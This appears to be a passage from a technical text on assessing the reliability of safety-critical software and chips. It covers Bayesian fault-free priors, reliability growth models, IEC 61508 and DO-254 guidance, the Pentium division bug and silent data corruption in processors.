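Assessors can get further if they bring in other evidence, such as proofs, code analysis and the developers' past work. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that this evidence should support a probability that the program has no faults of the kind that matter. Call this probability f, and let q be the program's PFD if it does have such faults. The chance of surviving n demands is then

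f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If f is 0.99, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it stays in service. No realistic amount of testing could give that assurance by itself.

The second term depends on q, which nobody knows, so conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst case. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) requires assessors to state only how likely the PFD is to lie in each of several ranges. It then finds the prior distribution that gives the most pessimistic prediction after the tests, out of all those that fit the assessors' statements.

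Suppose the assessors are 90% sure that the trip program is fault-free, and it passes 3,000 tests. If the remaining 10% belonged to a program that fails often, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If it belonged to one that fails once in a million demands, the fault would hardly matter over the next 3,000. The worst case lies between these, at a PFD of about 0.00024. A program with that PFD has a 49% chance of passing the tests and a 51% chance of failing at least once in the next 3,000 demands. The guaranteed chance of surviving those demands is

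(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) ≈ 0.974

The same formula gives these worst-case results for other starting beliefs:

| Belief that the program is fault-free, before testing | Chance of surviving as many demands again | Chance of surviving ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.927 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

The top row shows that the tests guarantee nothing if the assessors have no prior belief that the program is fault-free and make no other claim about its PFD. Most of the confidence in the lower rows existed before testing, so the basis for the 0.9 matters a great deal.

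One source is the developers' record. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who initially knows nothing about a development method, and then sees it succeed in all of n projects, should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A probability of 0.9 therefore requires eight successes, and 0.99 requires 98. The projects must also be similar to the new one, and somebody has to know that each of the earlier programs was fault-free, which raises the same problem as for the new program.

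Judging by fault counts, 0.9 is plausible only for small programs. Bishop took three faults per thousand lines as typical of good commercial practice. At that rate, if faults are scattered at random, a program could have only about 35 lines to reach 0.9. If only 25 in 800 faults are dangerous, as in Bishop's SIL 1 project, the limit rises to about 1,100 lines. That might be enough for a simple trip program but not for an operating system.

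The method also assumes that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt this assumption. If they start with too little confidence in the program, more failure-free tests can eventually make them less confident, because a program whose successes and failures come in long streaks could also produce a long run without failures.

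### A simple second channel

Littlewood and Rushby use the probability of being fault-free to justify a two-channel design, as the textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. Channel A does the full job and is too complex for anyone to believe it is fault-free. Channel B is very simple and can only bring the system to a safe state. The system fails dangerously only if both channels fail on the same demand.

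Multiplying the failure probabilities of two programs, A and B, is normally the wrong way to find the probability that both fail, because a demand that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply A's probability of failure by the probability that B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand, so the difficulty of a particular demand does not matter. They also assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B always fails when A does.

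The assessors' doubts about the two channels may still be linked, since one misunderstood requirement could spoil both. The calculation therefore adds a probability C for causes that defeat both channels. The chapter sets C at 10⁻⁵ and the other two probabilities at 10⁻³:

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the whole system to that level would take about 270,000 demands without a failure, whereas testing channel A to 10⁻³ takes 3,000. This saving depends on the assessors being 99.9% sure that B is perfect. If they are only 90% sure, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times worse. At 99.9%, over 90% of the total comes from C, which is a matter of judgement, much like β for a pair of valves.

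### What IEC and aviation accept

In Annex D, IEC allows software built to SIL 1 to be shown to achieve SIL 2 after enough successful use in many applications. IEC considers this approach particularly suitable for operating systems, compilers and libraries. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) thinks that the approach is close to infeasible for an operating system and that the annex gives non-experts too little information to apply the statistics successfully.

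Ladkin and Littlewood hoped the next edition would modify or replace Annex D, and IEC has chosen to revise it. The entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3* in Genorma's online catalogue of standards lists new wording, explanations and examples on proven-in-use claims among the main changes to Part 7.

In aviation, DO-178C lets a company propose service history as an alternative way of meeting objectives, but the company has to persuade the certification authority in each case. There is no table for converting service hours into a software level. Daniels and Tudor report that RTCA has directed a committee to write guidance on service history and on off-the-shelf and open-source software.

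Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators already rely on service history in a less formal way. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, but flight tests before certification include only about 1,000. That is far too few to predict a lifetime without failure, so regulators in effect need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If ten aircraft make 1,000 flights each in that time, the total is ten times the number of test flights. Given 99% confidence that the software is fault-free, the chance of no failure in those flights is at least 99.3%. The flights then become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

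This account fits what regulators do, but Rushby and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis and proposed experiments to test whether it works numerically and whether certifiers find it plausible. The account also means that some of the evidence comes from flights that already carry passengers. The Boeing 737 MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash.

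## Models that predict software reliability from the bugs found so far

Whenever a programmer fixes a bug that testers found, the count of failure-free demands has to restart, but software reliability growth models still use the earlier record. An engineer notes the time of each failure during testing, fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures, and extends the curve to estimate how often the latest version will fail.

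### Four models

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first of these models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with N bugs, that each bug causes failures at the same rate φ, and that programmers fix each one perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. After n fixes, the failure rate is

λ = (N − n) × φ

so every fix lowers it by the same amount. The engineer does not know N or φ, and chooses the values that make the observed failure times most likely.

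Goel and Okumoto turned a similar idea into a smooth curve in 1979. In their model, the expected number of bugs found by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the expected total number of bugs and b is the rate at which testing finds each one. The failure rate is the slope of this curve, ab × e^(−bt). If a is 100 and b is 0.01 per hour, then after 200 hours

bugs found = 100 × (1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 86

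failure rate = 100 × 0.01 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 per hour

The 14 or so remaining bugs still make the program fail about once every seven hours.

Both these models treat all bugs alike. Musa and Okumoto instead assumed in 1984 that early fixes help more than late ones, since the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In their model, each fix cuts the failure rate by roughly the same proportion, θ. If the rate starts at λ₀, then by time t the expected number of bugs found is (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt), and the failure rate is λ₀ ÷ (1 + λ₀θt).

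Littlewood and Verrall had already allowed for bad fixes in 1973. They treated the failure rate after each fix as a random variable with a gamma distribution and mean α/ψ(i), where i is the number of the next failure. The function ψ(i) normally grows with i, for example as β₁ + β₂i, so the program tends to improve, but any single fix may make it worse. The chance that the program runs for at least a time t after the previous fix before failure i is (ψ(i) / (ψ(i) + t))^α.

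Models that fit the bugs found so far similarly well can give very different predictions. The following table compares the Goel–Okumoto example with a Musa–Okumoto curve (θ = 0.0173) that also starts at one failure per hour and reaches 86 bugs after 200 hours.

| Hours of testing | Bugs found, Goel–Okumoto | Bugs found, Musa–Okumoto | Failures per hour, Goel–Okumoto | Failures per hour, Musa–Okumoto |
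|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 36 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 63 | 58 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 86 | 86 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 168 | 0.000045 | 0.055 |

During the first 200 hours the curves are never more than about five bugs apart, which is less than the variation chance would cause, so an engineer could hardly tell from the test record which one was right. But to get below 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the limit for SIL 1, the program needs about 1,150 hours of testing according to the Goel–Okumoto curve and 5.8 million hours, or 660 years, according to the other. The Goel–Okumoto curve reaches aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour after 12 weeks of continuous testing.

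### Checking predictions against later failures

Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood warned in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (1986) that different models can give very different answers, and proposed ways for users to find out which, if any, to trust. In the doctoral thesis *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* (1986), Abdel-Ghaly tried ten models on 18 sets of failure times. Each model predicted the next failure from the earlier ones, and repeated this to the end of the record.

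One of the checks is the u-plot. Before each failure, the model gives the probability that it will happen within any given time. After the failure, the engineer looks up the probability the model gave for the time the failure actually took. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are low, failures are arriving sooner than predicted and the model is too optimistic.

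On a system with 136 recorded failures, the Jelinski–Moranda model was clearly too optimistic and the Littlewood–Verrall model too pessimistic. The Jelinski–Moranda model repeatedly underestimated N, the total number of bugs. Its estimate was 55 after 40 failures, 99 after 80 and 106 after 100. Each estimate implied that testers had already found most of the bugs, but more kept appearing. The estimate of φ, which the model assumes is constant, also fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value. The Goel–Okumoto model was too optimistic on this system as well, but on another, with 86 failures, it was one of the most pessimistic.

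A model can pass the u-plot and still be useless. One deliberately crude method passed because its errors balanced out, though it predicted each gap between failures from only the previous one or two. Abdel-Ghaly therefore also compared models by their prequential likelihood, which is the product of the probability densities that a model gave to the failure times that then occurred. Up to the 95th failure, the likelihood for Jelinski–Moranda was 6.5 times that for Littlewood–Verrall. By the 135th, the likelihood for Littlewood–Verrall was over 800 times that for Jelinski–Moranda, so an engineer who had picked the model with the better record at the 95th failure would have picked the one that predicted the later failures less well.

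Abdel-Ghaly found that no model was best on all the data, though Jelinski–Moranda and its close relatives did badly on most of it. Littlewood supervised the thesis and had co-invented several of the competing models, but anyone can recompute the predictions behind the scores.

If a model's errors are consistent, an engineer can correct them. For example, if failures that the model gave a 30% chance of happening by a certain time happened by then 45% of the time, the engineer can replace 30% with 45% in the next prediction. Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990) developed this technique in *Recalibrating software reliability models* and found that it improved predictions in simulations. It helps only while the model keeps making the same kind of error. Also, predicting the next failure well doesn't show that a model can predict how much more testing a program needs to reach a target. Abdel-Ghaly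 left that second kind of prediction for further study.

Researchers have continued to publish new models. In February 2025 Derek Jones complained on a mailing list for safety engineers that papers fit curves to old failures but do not compare predictions with later ones. Littlewood (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, replied that methods for making this comparison had existed for about forty years, but agreed that there was still little published failure data. Littlewood had stopped working on growth models long ago because the many small variations seemed to bring only very minor gains in accuracy.

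### Four releases at Tandem

The best results come from a more modest task, predicting how many bugs will turn up in the first year after a release ships. Tandem Computers wanted such predictions for its own software. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, compared nine models on part of the software in four Tandem releases and found that the simple Goel–Okumoto curve worked best. Wood scaled the numbers to keep the originals confidential.

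| Release | Bugs found in testing | Further bugs predicted | Bugs found in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |

Three of the predictions are close. The second is eight times too high, but few customers used that release, so many of its bugs may have gone unnoticed. Wood then combined releases 2 and 3, whose tests had overlapped, and predicted 33 bugs, compared with 28 found. For release 4, Wood added test hours from other groups that were reporting many of the bugs. Wood defends these adjustments by saying they responded to differences visible during testing, but also writes that the overestimate prompted the closer look at release 2. The combined result is therefore weaker evidence than the others.

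The predictions also depended on how Wood measured testing time. Over the last five weeks, the predicted total number of bugs for release 4 rose only from 48 to 52 when time was measured in hours of computer use, but fell from 457 to 85 when it was measured in calendar time. Even with computer time, the predictions usually settled only after about 60% of the test period, and the 90% confidence intervals were often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining bugs.

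Wood did not try to predict how often a customer's system would fail, because it is hard to convert test hours into hours of normal use. A count of bugs is enough to decide how many support staff to hire, but assessing a safety function also requires knowing how often those bugs cause failures. Ten bugs that each cause a failure every week are far worse than ten that each cause one every thousand years.

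### Bugs that cause a failure once in 5,000 years

Failure rates vary widely from bug to bug. In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of design errors that customers had reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), a third of the reports concerned bugs that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. Customers encountered such bugs only because so many machines ran the software. On 5,000 machines, a bug of this kind causes about one failure a year.

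Ladkin infers that testing can find only the bugs behind two-thirds of failures. That does not follow if each report concerned a different bug, because the rarest third of the bugs would then cause much less than a third of the failures. But rare bugs matter more as testing removes the frequent ones.

Suppose a program has 50 bugs. Ten of them each cause a failure every 10 hours on average, ten every 100 hours, ten every 1,000, ten every 10,000 and ten every 100,000. If programmers fix each bug when it first causes a failure, the expected results are:

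| Hours of testing | Bugs left | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 210 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 27,000 |

Ten times as much testing makes a program only about ten times more reliable, because there are always rarer bugs left to find. An exponential model such as Goel–Okumoto leaves out these rarer bugs, so its predicted failure rate falls towards zero once testers have found most of the bugs it includes. Its long-range predictions can therefore be very optimistic.

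Nagel and Skrivan, of Boeing Computer Services, measured the failure rates of individual bugs by running a program repeatedly on independently generated inputs. In *Software reliability* (1981), they report that the rates varied widely and conclude that this invalidates many popular models. Each fix cut the program's failure rate by roughly the same proportion, as Musa and Okumoto later assumed.

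*Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* uses a model to reach an even more pessimistic conclusion, that developers would probably have to test a system for more than half of its useful life to find just a third of its bugs. This seems to conflict with the data from Tandem's first release, in which testing found 100 of the 134 bugs known after a year. But both could be true if most of the bugs in Tandem's software caused failures so rarely that nobody had encountered them yet.

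### A worst-case bound

An engineer can assume the worst case instead of guessing how failure rates vary between bugs. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that if a program starts with N bugs, its expected failure rate after T hours of use and correction has an upper limit, whatever the failure rates of the individual bugs.

A bug with failure rate λ has a chance of e^(−λT) of surviving T hours without causing a failure. If it causes one, the programmers remove it. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is therefore

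λ × e^(−λT)

This is small for a frequent bug, which will almost certainly be gone, and also for a very rare one, which will probably still be there but hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies between them, where the derivative is zero:

(1 − λT) × e^(−λT) = 0, so λ = 1/T

At that rate the bug contributes 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No bug can contribute more, so for N bugs

failure rate ≤ N ÷ (eT)

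With 100 bugs and 200 hours of testing, the bound is 0.18 failures per hour, not much above the 0.14 of the Goel–Okumoto example. By 1,150 hours, the Goel–Okumoto curve has reached SIL 1, but the bound is still 0.032 per hour, or one failure every 31 hours. The bound takes 3.7 million hours, or 420 years, to fall below 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, state the assumptions behind the bound. The operational profile must stay the same, the bugs must not affect each other, and programmers must correct each bug the first time it causes a failure. If a bug typically causes d failures before it is corrected, the bound is d times higher. The bound also limits only the average failure rate over many programs. A single bug with the worst-case rate of 1/T has a 37% chance of surviving, and a program that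 still contains it fails at that rate, which is nearly three times the bound.

The engineer still has to estimate N, but does not need to know the failure rate of any bug. Knowing something about how the rates are spread can tighten the bound. A bug deep inside a program causes a failure only if the program takes a particular path through many branches, so its failure rate is a product of many probabilities. Such products tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite an analysis in which this distribution fitted Adams's data better than Adams's own formula. For the IBM and Stratus operating systems they list, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the failure rate was between 2.6 and 3.5. At 3, the middle 95% of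 bugs differ in failure rate by a factor of up to about 130,000. The bound is then nearly three times lower than N/(eT), but this improvement is far too small to make 420 years practical.

### How many dangerous bugs a SIL allows

Bishop turned the bound round to calculate how many dangerous bugs a program may contain before testing if it is to meet a SIL afterwards. For SIL 1 and 10,000 hours of realistic testing, which is about 14 months,

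N ≤ e × 10⁻⁵ × 10,000 ≈ 0.27

An average of 0.27 bugs means that about 27 of every 100 programs developed in the same way may contain a dangerous bug, and the rest must have none.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Dangerous bugs allowed, on average | Required chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.73% |
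| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

Bishop suggested that such targets could replace IEC's lists of techniques, and that developers should have to show that their methods meet them. Each higher SIL would then require methods that leave a tenth as many dangerous bugs. This would link the techniques to a failure rate, which IEC's lists don't do, but developers would then have the difficult task of showing that a program has a 99.73% chance of containing no dangerous bug.

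The bound did hold in Bishop's 200,000-line project. Bishop used the rate at which developers were finding bugs to estimate that 20 to 40 remained when final testing began, including the one or two dangerous ones. Final testing lasted 1,060 hours, so the worst-case average time between failures for 40 bugs was 2.718 × 1,060 ÷ 40, or 72 hours.

| | Worst-case prediction | Observed in the next 3,000 hours |
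|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures of any kind | 72 to 144 | About 430 (seven bugs found) |
| Hours between dangerous failures | 1,440 to 2,880 | No dangerous failure |

The system did three to six times better than the worst case for failures of all kinds. If 3% of failures were dangerous, matching the share of dangerous bugs found in development, the time between dangerous failures would be about 14,000 hours. Bishop admits that nothing justifies the 3% assumption, and even with it, the time is only a seventh of what SIL 1 requires.

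Bishop adds that a program of only 10,000 lines, developed in the same way, would have about 0.05 dangerous bugs left and would therefore meet SIL 1. But the limit of 0.27 assumes 10,000 hours of testing. With this project's 1,060 hours, the limit is 0.029, and the smaller program would exceed it too.

### Release planning and safety cases

Littlewood wrote in 1996 that when software's reliability is modest, engineers can usually estimate it accurately from reliability growth data and can check that the estimates can be trusted. That suits a company like Tandem, which has to decide when to ship a product and how much support it will need. If its estimate of the number of bugs is off by 20%, the company loses some money and soon learns of the error from customers' reports.

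RTCA distrusts reliability growth models, and IEC insists on an identical version of the software. One good reason for both positions is that the version that goes into service contains the latest fixes, which have had the least testing. A fix can introduce a new bug, and a model fitted to earlier versions can allow for this only on average.

Assessors also do not need a growth model as proof for the pressure shutdown, because they can test the final version directly in 15 days. The developers could still use one to judge when the program is likely to pass, since one failure would mean starting the 15 days again. A reliable extrapolation would be valuable at SIL 4 or 10⁻⁹ per hour, where direct testing would take far too long, but the models disagree most at these levels.

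## Design faults in chips and programmable logic

The designer of the pressure shutdown could avoid software by putting the trip logic in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures. An engineer would write the logic as text in a hardware description language such as VHDL, and a tool would turn the text into connections between gates. If the engineer typed 100 bar instead of 10, the valve would stay open, as it did with the faulty program. Daniels and Tudor say that writing VHDL is very similar to programming and that their objections to software statistics could also apply to complex electronic hardware.

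A chip's failure rate covers random failures of its transistors and wiring. It doesn't include any design faults the chip may have, which IEC classes as systematic.

### The Pentium's missing table entries

The best-known design fault in a chip affected division on Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. The Pentium did long division two bits at a time. At each step it used the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder to look up the next digit of the answer in a 2,048-cell table. The digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the negative digits let a later step correct a digit that was slightly too large. Five cells that should have held 2 held 0, an error too big for later steps to correct.

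A division could reach one of those cells only if the divisor began with one of five bit patterns and continued with a long run of ones. In ordinary numbers, the divisor had to be just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or just below one of these multiplied by a power of two (Gwennap, 1994, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*). One such divisor is 3,145,727, which is one less than 3 × 2²⁰. When a faulty Pentium divided 4,195,835 by this number and then multiplied by it, the result was 4,195,579. Even with such a divisor, only some dividends gave a wrong answer.

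Intel said that a script had left five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip under a microscope, found 16 missing entries, of which 11 were harmless. Their positions suggest a mathematical mistake rather than a copying error, because the boundary of the table's region of 2s follows the wrong line. Intel corrected the design by filling every unused cell with 2, which also reduced the number of terms in the circuit by about a third.

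Intel's testers found the Pentium's division fault in mid-1994, when the chip was already on sale. That October a mathematician, Professor Nicely, noticed that three different Pentiums gave the same wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441, while older computers gave the right one. A programmer can correct a program and send it out within days, but Intel had to change the chip's manufacture and replace the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

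### 27,000 years or 24 days

Intel and IBM published very different estimates of how often a spreadsheet user would get a wrong result. Intel's figures appear in the reply by IBM Research (1994):

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that users divide | Every bit pattern equally likely | Results of simple decimal arithmetic |
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
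| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between wrong results | 27,000 years | 24 days |

(Nine billion divisions at 1,000 a day would actually take about 25,000 years.)

IBM's researchers argued that the numbers people divide are not random bit patterns. For example, a computer that works out 4.1 − 1.1 in binary gets a number very slightly below 3, which is the kind of divisor that can produce an error. They estimated that about one divisor in 1,000 was at risk and that one dividend in 100,000 would then give a wrong answer, or one wrong answer in 100 million divisions. This error rate accounts for a factor of 90 between the two estimates. The other factor, 4,200, comes from the number of divisions, as IBM assumed 15 minutes of continuous recalculation a day at nearly 5,000 divisions per second.

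Gwennap objects that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, because few of its numbers have changed. IBM had in effect treated these repeated divisions as independent trials. In terms of Ladkin's urn, the user keeps drawing the same ball. IBM also ignored how often people divide by small whole numbers, which lack the long run of ones required to trigger the fault.

The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt thought that no single error rate could describe the Pentium bug. His estimates ranged from one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable programs, according to Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*. The makers of Mathematica, a program for technical calculation, had a different mix of inputs. They report in *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug*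 (2018) that their large set of routine tests never triggered the fault naturally.

These estimates are compatible because they are based on different operational profiles. The same table with five wrong cells could fail once in thousands of years for one user and every few months for another, just as the trip program had a PFD of 0.0003 on one vessel and 0.006 on the next. But an estimate is useful only if its profile resembles how somebody uses the chip, and both companies had commercial reasons for the profiles they chose, since Intel wanted to avoid replacing millions of chips and IBM sold a competing processor.

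IBM's figure of one error per chip every 24 days may be too high for ordinary users. Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million faulty Pentiums, so that rate would have meant nearly 200,000 wrong results a day, yet apparently only Nicely noticed one in actual use. However, users could have missed errors because the chip gave no warning of a wrong result and more than 80% of the errors came after the sixth digit.

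Gwennap also quotes an estimate of 200 years for the Pentium's mean time between physical failures, which is about 570 FIT. Under Intel's usage profile, the design fault would add less than 1% to that rate. An engineer who ran 100 million divisions a day would get a wrong result about every three months, 800 times as often as the chip would physically fail. A handbook prediction of the failure rate would be the same for this engineer as for the user in Intel's profile.

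### Errata in current processors

Chip manufacturers publish the design faults they know of as "errata". Intel, quoted in *Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing* (Yan, 2025), defines errata as "design defects or errors" and tells designers to assume that all chips of a given revision have every fault listed for that revision.

*RemembERR*, a database of errata published between 2008 and 2022, contains 743 different faults in Intel Core processors and 385 in AMD processors. Some persisted through 11 generations of processors. About 49% of the faults appear only when two or more kinds of trigger coincide, so tests that vary one condition at a time would miss them. The manufacturers suggest no workaround for 36% of the Intel faults and 28% of the AMD ones.

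Some of these faults resemble Mandelbugs in software. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on processor testing, describes one in AMD's Zen 3 family that appears only under rare internal timing conditions. Another AMD fault could easily be mistaken for wear-out. According to NetBSD's *History log of /src/sys/arch/x86/x86/errata.c* (2023), a processor core may hang after about 1,044 days of running. Techzine attributes this to a timer bug, and rebooting avoids the hang. The NetBSD operating system instead waits 1,000 days and then turns off one of the processor's power-saving states. If a data centre started all its servers on the same day, they might begin to fail together almost three years later, although nothing in them had degraded.

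Designers find many more faults before a chip goes on sale. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on custom chip projects said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most of these failures delay the project and cost the company money but never reach a customer, and they include problems with power and timing as well as faulty logic. The study's sample is also fairly small, with 320 participants on such projects, and many of them work on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complex.

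The FPGA results matter more for safety because they concern faults that verification missed. In Wilson Research Group's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), 87% of projects reported non-trivial bugs that escaped into production, and Siemens EDA says that such escapes had risen by 2026. Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits from alarming results. Even if the true share is well below 87%, the designer who replaced the controller's software with an FPGA could not assume that the new logic was free of faults.

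### Simple and complex hardware in DO-254

Aviation regulators worried that companies could avoid the rules for software by moving a function into a chip. In April 2000, RTCA published DO-254 to cover the development of electronic hardware, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the same text as ED-80. Like DO-178C for software, DO-254 calls for evidence of careful development and does not assign failure rates to its assurance levels.

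DO-254 classifies hardware as simple or complex depending on whether engineers can test it completely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) calls a custom chip simple only if tests and analyses can together ensure that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions, and complex otherwise. The FAA's criteria include the number of functions, interfaces, clocks and internal states.

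A trip circuit that compares a 12-bit pressure reading with a fixed limit and stores nothing has only 4,096 possible inputs, and a tester can try them all. A divider for two numbers with 52 binary places each has 2¹⁰⁴ possible input pairs, about 2 × 10³¹, and testing them all at a billion per second would take over 600 trillion years.

Random tests could still have found the Pentium fault. If one division in 9 billion fails, about 27 billion random divisions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A finished Pentium could do that many in under four hours at Pratt's maximum rate of two million per second. Simulating a chip before manufacture is far slower, however, and correcting a fault afterward is expensive.

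For complex hardware, the applicant must produce DO-254 life-cycle data, which includes plans, requirements, design data, test procedures and a record of the exact configuration. The amount depends on the design assurance level. At levels A and B, someone independent must check that the requirements are correct and complete, and the applicant must specify how the chip should behave in abnormal and extreme conditions. Fewer objectives apply at level C, and the FAA does not require applicants to use its circular at level D.

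An appendix adds further methods for levels A and B:

- Elemental analysis checks that the tests have exercised each element of the design. The FAA accepts code coverage for this, meaning a measurement of which parts of the hardware description ran during simulation.
- Safety-specific analysis identifies the parts of a design on which safety depends, looks for design errors that could affect them, and adds requirements, protective features or tests.
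- Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a design has a required property.

A test suite judged only by coverage could easily have missed the Pentium fault. The missing entries had no circuit terms, so the tests could exercise every existing term without reaching the five bad cells. The FAA similarly warns that code coverage does not show whether the tests cover the requirements completely. Trying to prove that every cell obeyed the correct mathematical bounds would have exposed the fault, unless the engineers had used the same wrong boundary in the proof.

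### Bought-in designs and chips

The FAA first recognised DO-254 in a 2005 circular, *RTCA, Inc., Document RTCA/DO-254, Design Assurance Guidance for Airborne Electronic Hardware*, which applied only to complex custom chips at levels A to C. But hardware designers increasingly bought finished chips, or ready-made blocks of logic to put in their own chips. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) released broader guidance, AMC 20-152A, in July 2020 after four years of work, according to Patmos Engineering's *What is the Impact of AMC 20-152A on Your DO-254 Project?*. The FAA issued the matching AC 20-152A in October 2022.

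For custom chips, the new text clarifies the distinction between simple and complex devices and requires applicants to verify timing across variations in temperature, supply voltage and manufacture. Such variations exposed a design fault in an earlier Intel processor, the 386. Some copies multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed because the layout left too little electrical margin. Intel sold the faulty chips labelled "16 BIT S/W ONLY".

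An applicant who buys a block of logic must now assess its supplier. The FAA wants documentation, a list of known errors, evidence of trustworthy verification, and service experience that fits the intended use. If any of these is missing, the applicant must make up for it with further development assurance. In every case, the applicant must verify the block by itself and as part of the finished chip.

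Finished chips are harder to assess because the manufacturer rarely shares its design data. Functions that once sat on separate chips now share one, so a tester can no longer check the signals between them. The FAA asks for additional assurance for these reasons, and also because people may discover design errors after a chip goes on sale. Published errata lists help only with faults that somebody has already found.

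In 2026 the guidance still consists of the 2000 standard and these additions. Following them is optional, since EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* and the FAA's circular both allow other ways to achieve the same end. Wikipedia's *AC 20-152* calls the FAA's revision "a stop-gap measure" until RTCA releases a DO-254A.

IEC 61508 covers semiconductors in Part 2, its hardware part. In the 2010 edition, Annex E sets rules for redundant channels that share one chip, and Annex F lists techniques for avoiding design faults in custom and programmable chips, much as Part 3 does for software. The third edition moves both annexes and the semiconductor development model to a new Part 2-1. A chip designer following IEC 61508 has to meet a numerical target for physical failures and use prescribed methods against design faults. DO-254 covers only design faults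 and leaves failure rates to the aircraft's safety assessment.

### Cores that miscalculate

Errata affect every copy of a chip, but in 2021 engineers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) reported individual processors that calculated wrongly although others of the same design worked. These processors can give wrong answers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Facebook's engineers tested for it on hundreds of thousands of machines and warned that tracing a case could take months (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*). Google's engineers found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines, called them "mercurial", and attributed them to minor manufacturing defects (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021, *Cores that don't count*).

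Google has since published more detailed figures. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. This rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across computing platforms, and newer platforms were not clearly better.

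In tests of processors known to be defective, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every seven weeks. If that were typical of the one chip in 1,000 that corrupts data, the average over all chips would be 820 FIT (failures per billion hours). That looks like an ordinary hardware failure rate, but it describes hardly any chip, because most have no such defect and the few that do would fail about a thousand times as often as the average.

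The errors recur on the same chip, but not on every run, because voltage, temperature and the chip's internal state vary. This makes them hard to investigate. Manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of the chips that Google returned to them. Another 29% failed tests they had originally passed, so they had degraded in service, usually long before the end of their expected life and despite burn-in at the factory. Google chose which chips to return, so these percentages may not hold for defective chips in general.

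Large AI training runs are especially vulnerable to defective chips because they use thousands of chips at once, and one chip's bad result can spread to the others. Mitra and colleagues checked defective AI accelerators during training and found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 chips with one bad chip per 1,000 would produce a wrong output about every three days if nobody removed the bad chips. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives one event every one to two weeks for large runs, which is fairly close to this rough estimate.

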